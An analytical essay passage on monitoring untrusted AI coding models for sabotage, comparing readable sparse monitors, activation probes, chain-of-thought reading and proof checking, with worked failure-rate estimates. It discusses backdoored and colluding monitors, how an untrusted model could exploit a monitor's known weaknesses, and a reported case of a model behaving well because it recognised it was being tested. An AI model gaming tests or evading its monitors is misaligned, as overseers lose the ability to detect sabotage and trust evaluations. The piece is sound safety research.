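Inspection also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that some networks can contain hidden behaviour that no feasible inspection would find, even with full access to the weights.

That result does not cover weight-sparse transformers. When the weights are fully visible, it applies only to networks with one hidden layer that are built on random numbers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this kind of result to deep networks, but only if the first layer is a table of random numbers that training never changes. Gao and colleagues' models have no such layer.

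Bogdanov and colleagues also describe an earlier result that applies to some language models, but even the honest versions of those models must contain deliberately scrambled programs. Operators who insist on a readable monitor could reject any model containing such a program if they could distinguish it from parts that nobody has explained yet. Those unexplained parts include most of the nonzero weights in the weight-sparse models tested so far.

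The lack of a proof for weight-sparse models doesn't mean that inspection will always work on them. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on one randomly chosen input. A defender then sees the function and an input, and must judge whether that input is the trigger. If the function is a small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, a fast and reliable defence exists, at least when all inputs are equally likely. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for programs in general. This supports the idea that restricting a model's form can make it safer to inspect, but nobody has shown whether weight sparsity is restrictive enough.

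What can be proved about a hidden behaviour also depends on how it got into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the rule for the trigger entered only through the labels of training examples, a defender can reconstruct it with as many labelled examples as the attacker used, because any training procedure that can teach the model the rule can also teach it to the defender. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and the operators of a new monitor probably have none.

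Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible when the correct answers have certain mathematical properties, such as nearly following a simple formula. Nobody knows of such a formula for sabotage. Operators have a more practical defence against the hidden behaviours in the 2022 proof that survive full inspection. An attacker creates these behaviours by tampering with the random numbers used in training, so operators can prevent this by generating the numbers themselves and controlling the training.

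## How much safety does a verified monitor add?

Replacing a capable monitor with a weaker, verified one would usually make a system less safe, unless the capable monitor is very likely to be working against its operators. A verified monitor is more useful as a second check, and operators can also read it to learn which mistakes it will make.

Call a monitor *compromised* if it works against its operators, for example because it colludes with the untrusted model or contains a backdoor. Let $c$ be the probability that the monitor is compromised, and $m$ its miss rate if it is honest. In the worst case, a compromised monitor misses all sabotage. The chance that a given piece of sabotage gets through is then

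$$F = c + (1-c)\,m$$

This formula is only an illustration, and nobody has measured $c$ for a real monitor. But it puts dishonesty and incompetence on the same scale, so operators can see which is the bigger problem.

### Replacing a stronger monitor

Suppose a conventional monitor has a 5% chance of being compromised and misses 30% of sabotage if it is not compromised. It fails 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30, or 33.5%, of the time. If its operators could verify it perfectly without changing it, the chance of compromise would fall to zero and the failure rate to 30%. Reducing the unverified monitor's miss rate from 30% to about 26% would achieve the same failure rate.

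A perfectly verified replacement fails only through its own misses, so it is better than the conventional monitor if it misses less than 33.5%. Readable models are currently far behind ordinary ones, so suppose the replacement misses 80%. It is then better only if $c + (1-c) \times 0.3 > 0.8$, so $c$, the probability that the conventional monitor is working against its operators, must be above about 71%. Operators who thought the probability was that high would probably not use the monitor at all.

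The table shows how the result depends on the conventional monitor. The verified monitor misses 80% in every row. The last column assumes that the two monitors fail independently and that engineers read everything either one flags.

| Chance of compromise | Miss rate if honest | Conventional monitor fails | Verified monitor fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 33.5% | 80% | 26.8% |
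| 50% | 30% | 65% | 80% | 52% |
| 80% | 30% | 86% | 80% | 68.8% |
| 5% | 1% | 6% | 80% | 4.8% |

In the last row, the conventional monitor is so good that most of the remaining risk is that it has been compromised. Verifying it perfectly would cut its failure rate from 6% to 1%. Verification is therefore most valuable for very capable monitors, which are also the hardest to interpret.

### Adding a verified monitor as a second check

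Adding the verified monitor to the conventional one lowers the failure rate from 33.5% to 26.8%, because it catches a fifth of what the conventional monitor misses. The benefit is smaller if the two monitors make correlated errors. If the verified monitor misses everything that an uncompromised conventional monitor misses, it helps only when the conventional monitor is compromised, and the failure rate is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.30, or 32.5%. If it catches only sabotage that an uncompromised conventional monitor would miss, the rate falls to 13.5%. Developers should therefore train the verified monitor on the kinds of sabotage that the conventional one handles badly, even if this makes it worse on average.

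A second monitor also raises more false alarms. If each monitor has a 1% false alarm rate and they rarely flag the same harmless changes, a company that produces 1,000 code changes a day gets about 20 false alarms instead of ten. Engineers who can read only ten changes might read five from each monitor. If that raises the conventional monitor's miss rate to 40% and the verified monitor's to 85%, the joint failure rate is (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40) × 0.85, or 36.6%, which is worse than using the conventional monitor alone. The engineers might need to limit the verified monitor to one or two of the ten changes they read.

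The case for a second monitor is much stronger if the untrusted model makes several attempts and one catch is enough to end its deployment. A compromised monitor misses every attempt, however many there are. If an honest monitor's misses are independent, the chance that the conventional monitor misses all of five attempts is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.3^5 \approx 5.2\%$$

Almost all of the conventional monitor's risk of missing all five attempts comes from the chance that it is compromised. The verified monitor alone misses all five 33% of the time, but both monitors together miss all five only 1.7% of the time. Adding the verified monitor therefore removes about two thirds of the risk, compared with a fifth for a single attempt. With 14 or more attempts, the verified monitor alone does better than the conventional one, whose failure rate cannot fall below 5%. These figures are optimistic because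 a monitor that misses a flaw once may miss it every time.

### What an incomplete inspection is worth

Nobody can yet verify a whole language model, so in practice an inspection would lower $c$ without bringing it to zero. Suppose that inspectors would find a harmful mechanism with probability $d$ if the monitor contained one, and that they find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the monitor is compromised becomes

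$$c' = \frac{c\,(1-d)}{1-cd}$$

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found robust explanations for 15% of the nonzero weights in one sparse model. If this gave inspectors a 15% chance of finding a harmful mechanism, a clean result would lower $c$ from 5% to 4.3%, and the conventional monitor's failure rate from 33.5% to 33.0%. The true chance could be higher if the mechanism uses many weights, which would give inspectors several opportunities to notice it, or lower if it waits for a rare trigger, since it may then have no effect on the text they study.

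An inspection can even make a system less safe if people overestimate how much it covered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of researchers who report that a model has no circuit for deception after examining only 30% of its computation. The survey recommends that researchers say which parts they examined and how, and combine the inspection with behavioural tests.

### Predicting a monitor's mistakes

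In the example with a 5% chance of compromise, honest mistakes cause 85% of the failures. Inspection can help with these too, if it shows operators where a monitor will go wrong. The best example is the circuit for nested brackets that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand.

The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and closes two brackets if the average is above a threshold $\theta$. A nested list with two opening brackets should therefore get the wrong ending once it has more than $2/\theta$ tokens. If $\theta$ were 0.15, for example, this would happen after 13 tokens. As Gao and colleagues predicted, long lists mislead the complete model, and its mistakes closely follow the strength of the channel that carries the average.

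Dense models of similar ability share this weakness, so a readable model might be useful even if operators don't use it as their monitor. They could study it to find likely weaknesses, then test a stronger dense monitor for the same ones. So far the evidence for this comes from one simple task, and a small model's weaknesses may be a poor guide to those of a much more capable one.

Once operators know about a weakness, they can work around it, for example by sending long lists to an ordinary program that counts brackets exactly, or by retraining the model on long lists and inspecting the circuit again. Suppose a known weakness accounts for a third of an honest monitor's misses, and another check catches all of those cases. The miss rate falls from 30% to 20%, and the total failure rate falls from 33.5% to 24%, whereas perfect verification only reduced the total failure rate to 30%.

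Understanding a network can also help people build a better one. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes tiny networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. After analysing a 32-parameter network that was right 98.5% of the time on lists of three, ARC's researchers built an improved version by hand that was right 99.99% of the time. Their partial understanding of a 432-parameter network, which was right 95.3% of the time on lists of ten, was enough to design a somewhat larger one that reached 99%.

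#### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Inspecting a model can also reveal that it relies on something irrelevant, as it did with the bracket circuit. The circuit averages over all the text so far, including comments, which Python ignores. Gao and colleagues predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in a comment could make the model treat a flat list as nested, and it did. With the invented threshold of 0.15, a flat list with one opening bracket among ten tokens has an average of 0.1, so the model correctly writes one closing bracket. Adding a three-token comment that contains another opening bracket raises the average to 2/13, or about 0.154, so the model writes two closing brackets.

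A code monitor could do well in tests for a similarly bad reason, such as recognising who wrote the sabotaged examples. Testers would notice this only if they thought to vary the author. Inspectors who traced the score back to its causes might notice it even if they hadn't suspected it beforehand.

A readable model can still use the wrong evidence, however. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a test of classifiers built on a few readable features, which a separate tool had extracted from a language model. The company's researchers had expected these classifiers to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary ones, but the classifiers mostly did not. Operators still have to find and remove the irrelevant features.

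### Should the monitor's design be secret?

An explanation of a monitor's weaknesses would also help an untrusted model choose sabotage that the monitor misses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that published explanations of safety mechanisms can help attackers and advises researchers to withhold details when the danger is great enough.

Operators therefore have good reason to keep inspection reports and the monitor's weights away from the model it monitors. But secrecy may not last. Gao and colleagues released the weights and circuits of their sparse models, so a company that built its monitor from one of them would start from a public design. Published research may also end up in later models' training data. And if similar models share weaknesses, as they did with long lists, an untrusted model could learn about a monitor without access to it.

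Repairing a weakness is safer than hiding it, because no one can exploit a weakness that has been repaired. Secrecy helps most while operators are working on a repair, or when they do not know how to fix the weakness. But it makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims about its monitor. A reasonable compromise is to let independent inspectors see everything but publish only the scope of their inspection and their conclusions.

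### Can interpretability provide real assurance?

Researchers disagree about whether inspecting a model could ever make people confident that it is not deceiving them. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues for trying to understand neural networks completely. Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models at OpenAI, compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives only a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. Someone who then uses a debugger may discover that several of their assumptions were wrong.

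Gao's best argument is that people who know why a safeguard works have a better idea of which changes would break it. They may therefore get a warning before it fails, unlike people who know only that it has worked so far. This is a good reason to want readable monitors, since operators will keep updating their monitors and using them on new models.

A commenter on Gao's essay replied that full understanding is probably impossible. AI systems absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, people would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. Experiments can mislead them about this because of *self-repair*, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers switch one part off.

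This objection is weaker for a small monitor, which contains much less detail than a frontier model. But current methods struggle even with tiny networks. ARC considers a network well understood only if people can estimate its accuracy from its structure, without sampling its answers. For a network with ten parameters, a handful of calculations gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. Testing would have required tens of thousands of examples to be as precise. Operators would very much want this kind of estimate for a monitor, because it could reveal failures too rare to show up in tests.

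The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC's researchers have put substantial effort into the 432-parameter network and still do not fully understand it. They made sense of five of its 16 neurons, partly because those five have few strong connections. Most of the others are more densely connected, which suggests that weight sparsity could help. Even so, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has about 300,000 times as many as the 32-parameter network.

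#### The problem of proving a negative

Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) argues against relying on inspection. Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to think inspection was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda's strongest argument is that it is hard to prove a deceptive mechanism is absent. Finding one would tell researchers a lot, but they might fail to find one because they overlooked or misunderstood it. Nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before a clean result was convincing.

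Careful explanations can also turn out to be incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2023 explanation of how small networks had learned a type of algebra. Other researchers argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a later study found both incomplete. If this can happen with small networks that do one precisely defined task, inspectors should be cautious about claiming to understand a code monitor.

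One commenter on Nanda's essay suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and use it as a trusted overseer. Another replied that existing explanations account for only about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover. A third worried that many parts could each make sense alone but still do something unexpected together.

The suggestion is more practical for a small monitor, because operators could delete every weight they cannot explain and test what is left. This would lower $c$ but raise $m$. The reduced monitor would have to miss less than 33.5% of sabotage to outperform the conventional monitor in the first example. A model that kept only 15% of its nonzero weights would probably miss far more, so this approach has to wait until people can explain much more of the model.

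An unreliable inspection method is still useful as one safeguard among several if its errors differ from those of the others, so Nanda does not conclude that people should give up on inspection. Similarly, in the second-monitor example, a monitor that misses 80% of sabotage still lowers the joint failure rate if its misses are independent of the first monitor's.

#### Testing the inspectors

Partial understanding of a model has already helped researchers discover that a safety result was misleading. Google DeepMind describes how Anthropic's usual safety tests found no misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, and behaved well in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signal associated with this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

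Google DeepMind's researchers have moved away from trying to understand whole models and want to judge interpretability by how well it performs on practical tasks. They see no sign that models designed to be readable will become cheap enough to use at the frontier. This cost matters less for monitors, which don't have to be frontier models, but it still makes it harder for a readable monitor to keep up with the models it watches.

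One of their practical examples would suit monitors well. Researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who do not know the goal try to discover it. Running this test on monitors would give an estimate of $d$, the chance that an inspection finds a harmful mechanism. If inspectors found the hidden behaviour in 80% of the test monitors, a clean inspection of a new monitor would lower $c$ from 5% to about 1%. The estimate could be too optimistic, because a behaviour planted for a test may be easier to find than one that an attacker designed to survive inspection.

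## What other checks could do the same job?

A program that checks mathematical proofs can do part of the job better than a small transparent monitor, because its result does not depend on how capable or dishonest the untrusted model is. But it works only where people can specify exactly what the untrusted model's code must do. Operators could instead examine the model's internal activity, read its written reasoning, or study a readable model trained to mirror it. These methods don't require an exact specification, but each relies on something the untrusted model produces.

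| Check | What operators have to trust | What people can inspect | Ability lost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transparent monitor | That the monitor has no other purpose and can recognise sabotage | Some circuits so far, and in principle everything | Large, for weight-sparse models | No published test as a monitor |
| Probe on internal activity | That the activity means what it meant in the training examples | The probe, but not the features it reads | None | Developers already use simple methods of this kind |
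| Written reasoning | That the model writes down the reasoning it acts on | All of the text | None directly | Useful today, but becoming less dependable |
| Bridged sparse model | That the readable copy leaves out nothing important | The copy's circuits | None in the original model | Two small experiments |
| Proof checker | The specification, the description of the machine and the checker | All three | None, but code without a proof fails the check | Proofs about widely used software |

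### Reading the model's internal activity

While an untrusted model writes code, it computes a list of numbers at every token, called its activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates the chance that the model is doing something its operators want to know about, such as planting a flaw. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

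where $h$ is the list of activations at one token, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Developers choose $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high on examples of sabotage and low on examples of honest work.

Suppose the model has only three channels, with $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, and the probe has $w = (1, 0.5, 2)$ and $b = -1$. The weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 + 1, or 2.5. Adding $b$ gives 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is a probability of about 0.82. Operators could score a whole code change by averaging the probabilities over its tokens or taking the highest one.

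A probe adds almost no computation, because the untrusted model has to compute the activations anyway. With 10,000 channels, a linear probe needs about 20,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate dense monitor with 1 billion weights needs about 2 billion, or 100,000 times as many, and a weight-sparse monitor of the same ability would need far more than the dense one.

The activations may also contain information that the code does not, such as whether a flaw is deliberate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an internal signal for recognising tests, which gives some reason to expect this.

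A linear probe is also easier to understand than any circuit in a weight-sparse model, and it is too simple to encode a plan, so collusion is hardly a concern. Its inputs, however, are features of the untrusted model. In the example, an inspector can see that the first channel contributed most to the score, but cannot tell from the probe's weights what that channel represents. To find out, the inspector would have to interpret the untrusted model, which a small readable monitor was supposed to make unnecessary.

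The probe therefore depends heavily on the examples used to train it. Developers have few records of models that chose to sabotage their work, so they may have to instruct a model to do it. The activations will then reflect the instruction as well as the sabotage, and the probe may learn to detect the instruction. It could do very well on a test built in the same way and still miss sabotage by a model that had no such instruction. Operators also have to retrain and retest the probe whenever they change the untrusted model, because the same channels may mean something different in the new version, whereas a monitor that reads code can stay the same.

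### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they act. A monitor that reads this text may detect the purpose of an action as well as the action itself. METR's monitors, for example, caught far more of GPT-5's secret side tasks when they could read its reasoning. People can inspect the text without special tools, and monitoring it doesn't make the model less capable.

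In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods. They warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might not last, so they advised developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

Recent evidence supports the warning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that models had little control over what their written reasoning contained, which the company considered reassuring. Its later work, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), is less reassuring. It assesses monitorability indirectly, by measuring how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing,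 and some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Rewarding models for good results, or training them on text from other models, can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

The AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of new models. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

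Developers may be able to slow this trend by avoiding some architectures or training methods, but this might make the model less capable. A small transparent monitor that reads only code does not have this problem, because its own workings stay just as readable as the untrusted model improves, although it would still fall further behind that model in ability.

### Coupling a readable model to a dense one

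Gao and colleagues also tried to use a weight-sparse model to explain an ordinary dense one. If this worked, people could keep using the dense model without losing capability, and study the sparse one to understand how the dense one works.

Gao and colleagues train a sparse model with the same number of layers as the dense one and connect the two with *bridges*. There is one bridge before each attention step and one before each layer of neurons. Each consists of an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back. Leaving out constants, they compute

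$$\hat{s} = \mathrm{AbsTopK}(E\,d) \qquad\qquad \hat{d} = D\,s$$

Here $d$ and $s$ are the dense and sparse activations at the same point, $\hat{d}$ and $\hat{s}$ are their estimates, and $E$ and $D$ are tables of weights learned in training. AbsTopK keeps the $K$ numbers furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero.

Training rewards the bridges for accurate translations in both directions. It also includes runs that switch between the two models. A run might start in the dense model, cross a bridge and finish in the sparse model, and the final prediction should match what the dense model would have predicted alone. This second requirement matters because a translation can be accurate on average and still lose a small detail that changes the output.

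The decoder lets researchers test an explanation on the dense model. Suppose they think one sparse channel records the type of quotation mark, with +1 for double and −1 for single. They switch it from +1 to −1, a change of −2. If the decoder's weights for that channel are (0.3, −0.2, 0.5), the dense activations change by −2 times those weights, or (−0.6, 0.4, −1.0). If the explanation is right, the dense model should be more likely to write a single quotation mark.

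Gao and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind on a four-layer dense model. In the first, they gave the model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse channel for the type of mark. The probability that the model would close the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

The second experiment used the Python rule that a `while True` line must end in a colon, but `return True` is followed by a new line. One channel in the sparse model was strongly negative throughout lines that began with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which need a colon. The researchers gave the dense model a `return True` line and changed this channel to the value it would have in a `while True` line. A colon became more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the first experiment, so they may have changed only part of what the dense model uses for this prediction.

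These results are encouraging but preliminary. The researchers chose each channel by hand, and each task was a choice between two tokens. The experiments show that a translated change can affect the dense model in the expected way, but not that the dense model reaches its answer through the same circuit.

Sparse models are also so inefficient that Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to use them to explain everything a frontier model does. They suggest covering much less, for example by training a bridged model only on situations that involve deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. Such a model could still support a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

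The narrow version could miss sabotage, because the sparse model would learn only from situations its developers collected, and they would have to know in advance what deception by the untrusted model looks like. If the untrusted model did something quite different, the sparse model might not reproduce it, and inspectors could read every circuit without finding any sign of it. Operators could compare the two models on new inputs and investigate any large disagreement.

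Bridges could also connect a readable model to a dense monitor instead of to the untrusted model. The company would keep the dense monitor's higher catch rate and gain some insight into its scores, but any part of the monitor that the readable model failed to reproduce would remain unexplained.

### Checking a proof instead of judging the code

In the fourth approach, the untrusted model writes the code and a mathematical proof that the code meets a specification. A small program checks the proof, and the company runs the code only if the proof is valid. Computer scientists have studied this idea, called *proof-carrying code*, since the 1990s. The proof is about the code under review, unlike the proofs about transparent models, which concerned the monitor.

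#### Why a weak checker is enough

A proof is a list of claims, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The checker confirms that every step uses a rule correctly. It does not have to find the proof, understand its strategy or guess the author's intentions.

As an example, suppose a program reads from a list whose ten entries are numbered 0 to 9. It takes any whole number $x$ from 0 upwards, sets $y$ to the smaller of $x$ and 4, sets $i$ to $2y + 1$, and reads entry $i$. The specification is that the program never reads past the end of the list, so $i$ must be at most 9. The untrusted model supplies this proof:

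| Claim | Rule |
|---|---|
| $y \le 4$ | The smaller of two numbers is at most either of them |
| $2y \le 8$ | Doubling both sides keeps the order |
| $2y + 1 \le 9$ | Adding the same number to both sides keeps the order |
| $i \le 9$ | The program sets $i$ to $2y + 1$ |

These four lines cover every possible $x$, which testing could not do. Suppose the model replaces the 4 in the program with a 5. If $x$ is 5, then $i$ is 11 and the program reads past the end. The same rules now give $y \le 5$, $2y \le 10$ and $i \le 11$. To reach $i \le 9$, the proof would need a step that no rule allows, and the checker would reject the proof at that step.

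The general argument is just as short. Every rule leads from true claims to true claims, so a proof that starts from true claims and follows the rules can only end in a true one. If $P$ is a program, $S$ a specification and $\pi$ a proposed proof, then for every $\pi$

$$\text{Check}(P, S, \pi) = \text{accept} \;\Rightarrow\; P \text{ satisfies } S$$

This property is called *soundness*. It holds no matter who wrote $\pi$, so a more capable model has no better chance of getting a false claim accepted, provided that the rules are right and the checker applies them correctly. The checker then catches 100% of violations of the specification regardless of the capability gap, which no language model used as a monitor can guarantee.

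A sound checker accepts only correct code, but it also rejects correct code if the untrusted model cannot find a proof or makes a mistake in one. These rejections are its false alarms, and a stronger model should cause fewer of them. The check therefore becomes more useful as the untrusted model improves, while a small monitor's job becomes harder.

The checker also meets Anderson's old requirement that a security mechanism be small enough to analyse completely. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects nonsense before it can do harm, and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify.

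#### What AI systems have proved about real software

Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software because experts needed years to write the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

*Fuzz tests* run a library on large numbers of varied inputs to check for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a specification. For 239 test programs, Claude then proved that no input under 64 MB would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed check within the program. The work took a few weeks.

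The proofs are far too long for people to read, but nobody has to, because the core of a proof system called Rocq checks every step. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports about 180 million lines in total, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

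The guarantee covers only programs that do one thing at a time and use a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. It applies only to the chosen test programs, so the same libraries may contain other bugs. Claude also could not prove some of the targets.

Other groups have extended the method beyond RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about the complete behaviour of a program on x86 processors, which are much more widely used but harder to describe. All these projects verify the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

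*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind verified security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal, as well as the absence of crashes. One such property is that someone who steals a user's keys today still cannot read that user's old messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, containing the specifications and the description of the processor. A company checking this work would therefore have to read about one line for every 250 lines of proof.

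#### What a correct proof leaves unchecked

The method can fail in those trusted lines. If the specification is wrong, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong thing. In the example with ten entries, the specification requires only that the program stay inside the list. If the program reads entry $2y + 1$ when it should read entry $2y$, it is wrong every time, but the proof is still valid. Similarly, a library proven never to crash could still return incorrect results, which would go unnoticed unless the test program happened to check them.

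Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part of verification becomes deciding what to prove and how to describe the system. This matters even more when the author of the code is untrusted, because a model that also writes the specification could leave out the requirement that its code breaks. People, or a model they trust, have to write the specification or at least read it carefully.

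A mistake can also be in software that the proof relies on but does not cover. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used program for compressing data. The tests found a memory error in the supporting software that ran the program.

Without a specification, the checker has nothing to check, and much everyday code normally lacks one. For example, an engineer can say in one sentence that a page should be easier to use, but cannot turn that sentence into mathematics.

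Even without a definition of sabotage, a company could require every change to come with a proof of a few general properties, for example that code for formatting dates never opens a network connection. This would completely rule out some kinds of sabotage, but not code that formats dates wrongly.

Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues (2026), in *PDD Kit*, describe a prototype from GitHub and Microsoft in which engineers first agree on what the software should do. A coding agent then writes the program and a proof, and a separate tool checks the proof. The agent uses tests for whatever cannot be proved. The engineers read a short summary instead of every line. The project is too new to show whether people notice mistakes in specifications more reliably than mistakes in code.

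Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 daily code changes had complete and correct specifications. The checker could handle those, and a monitor would rank the other 700 for the engineers. Their ten close readings would then cover 1.4% of the unproved changes instead of 1%. But the engineers would also have to read any new specifications, which might leave time for fewer than ten code changes.
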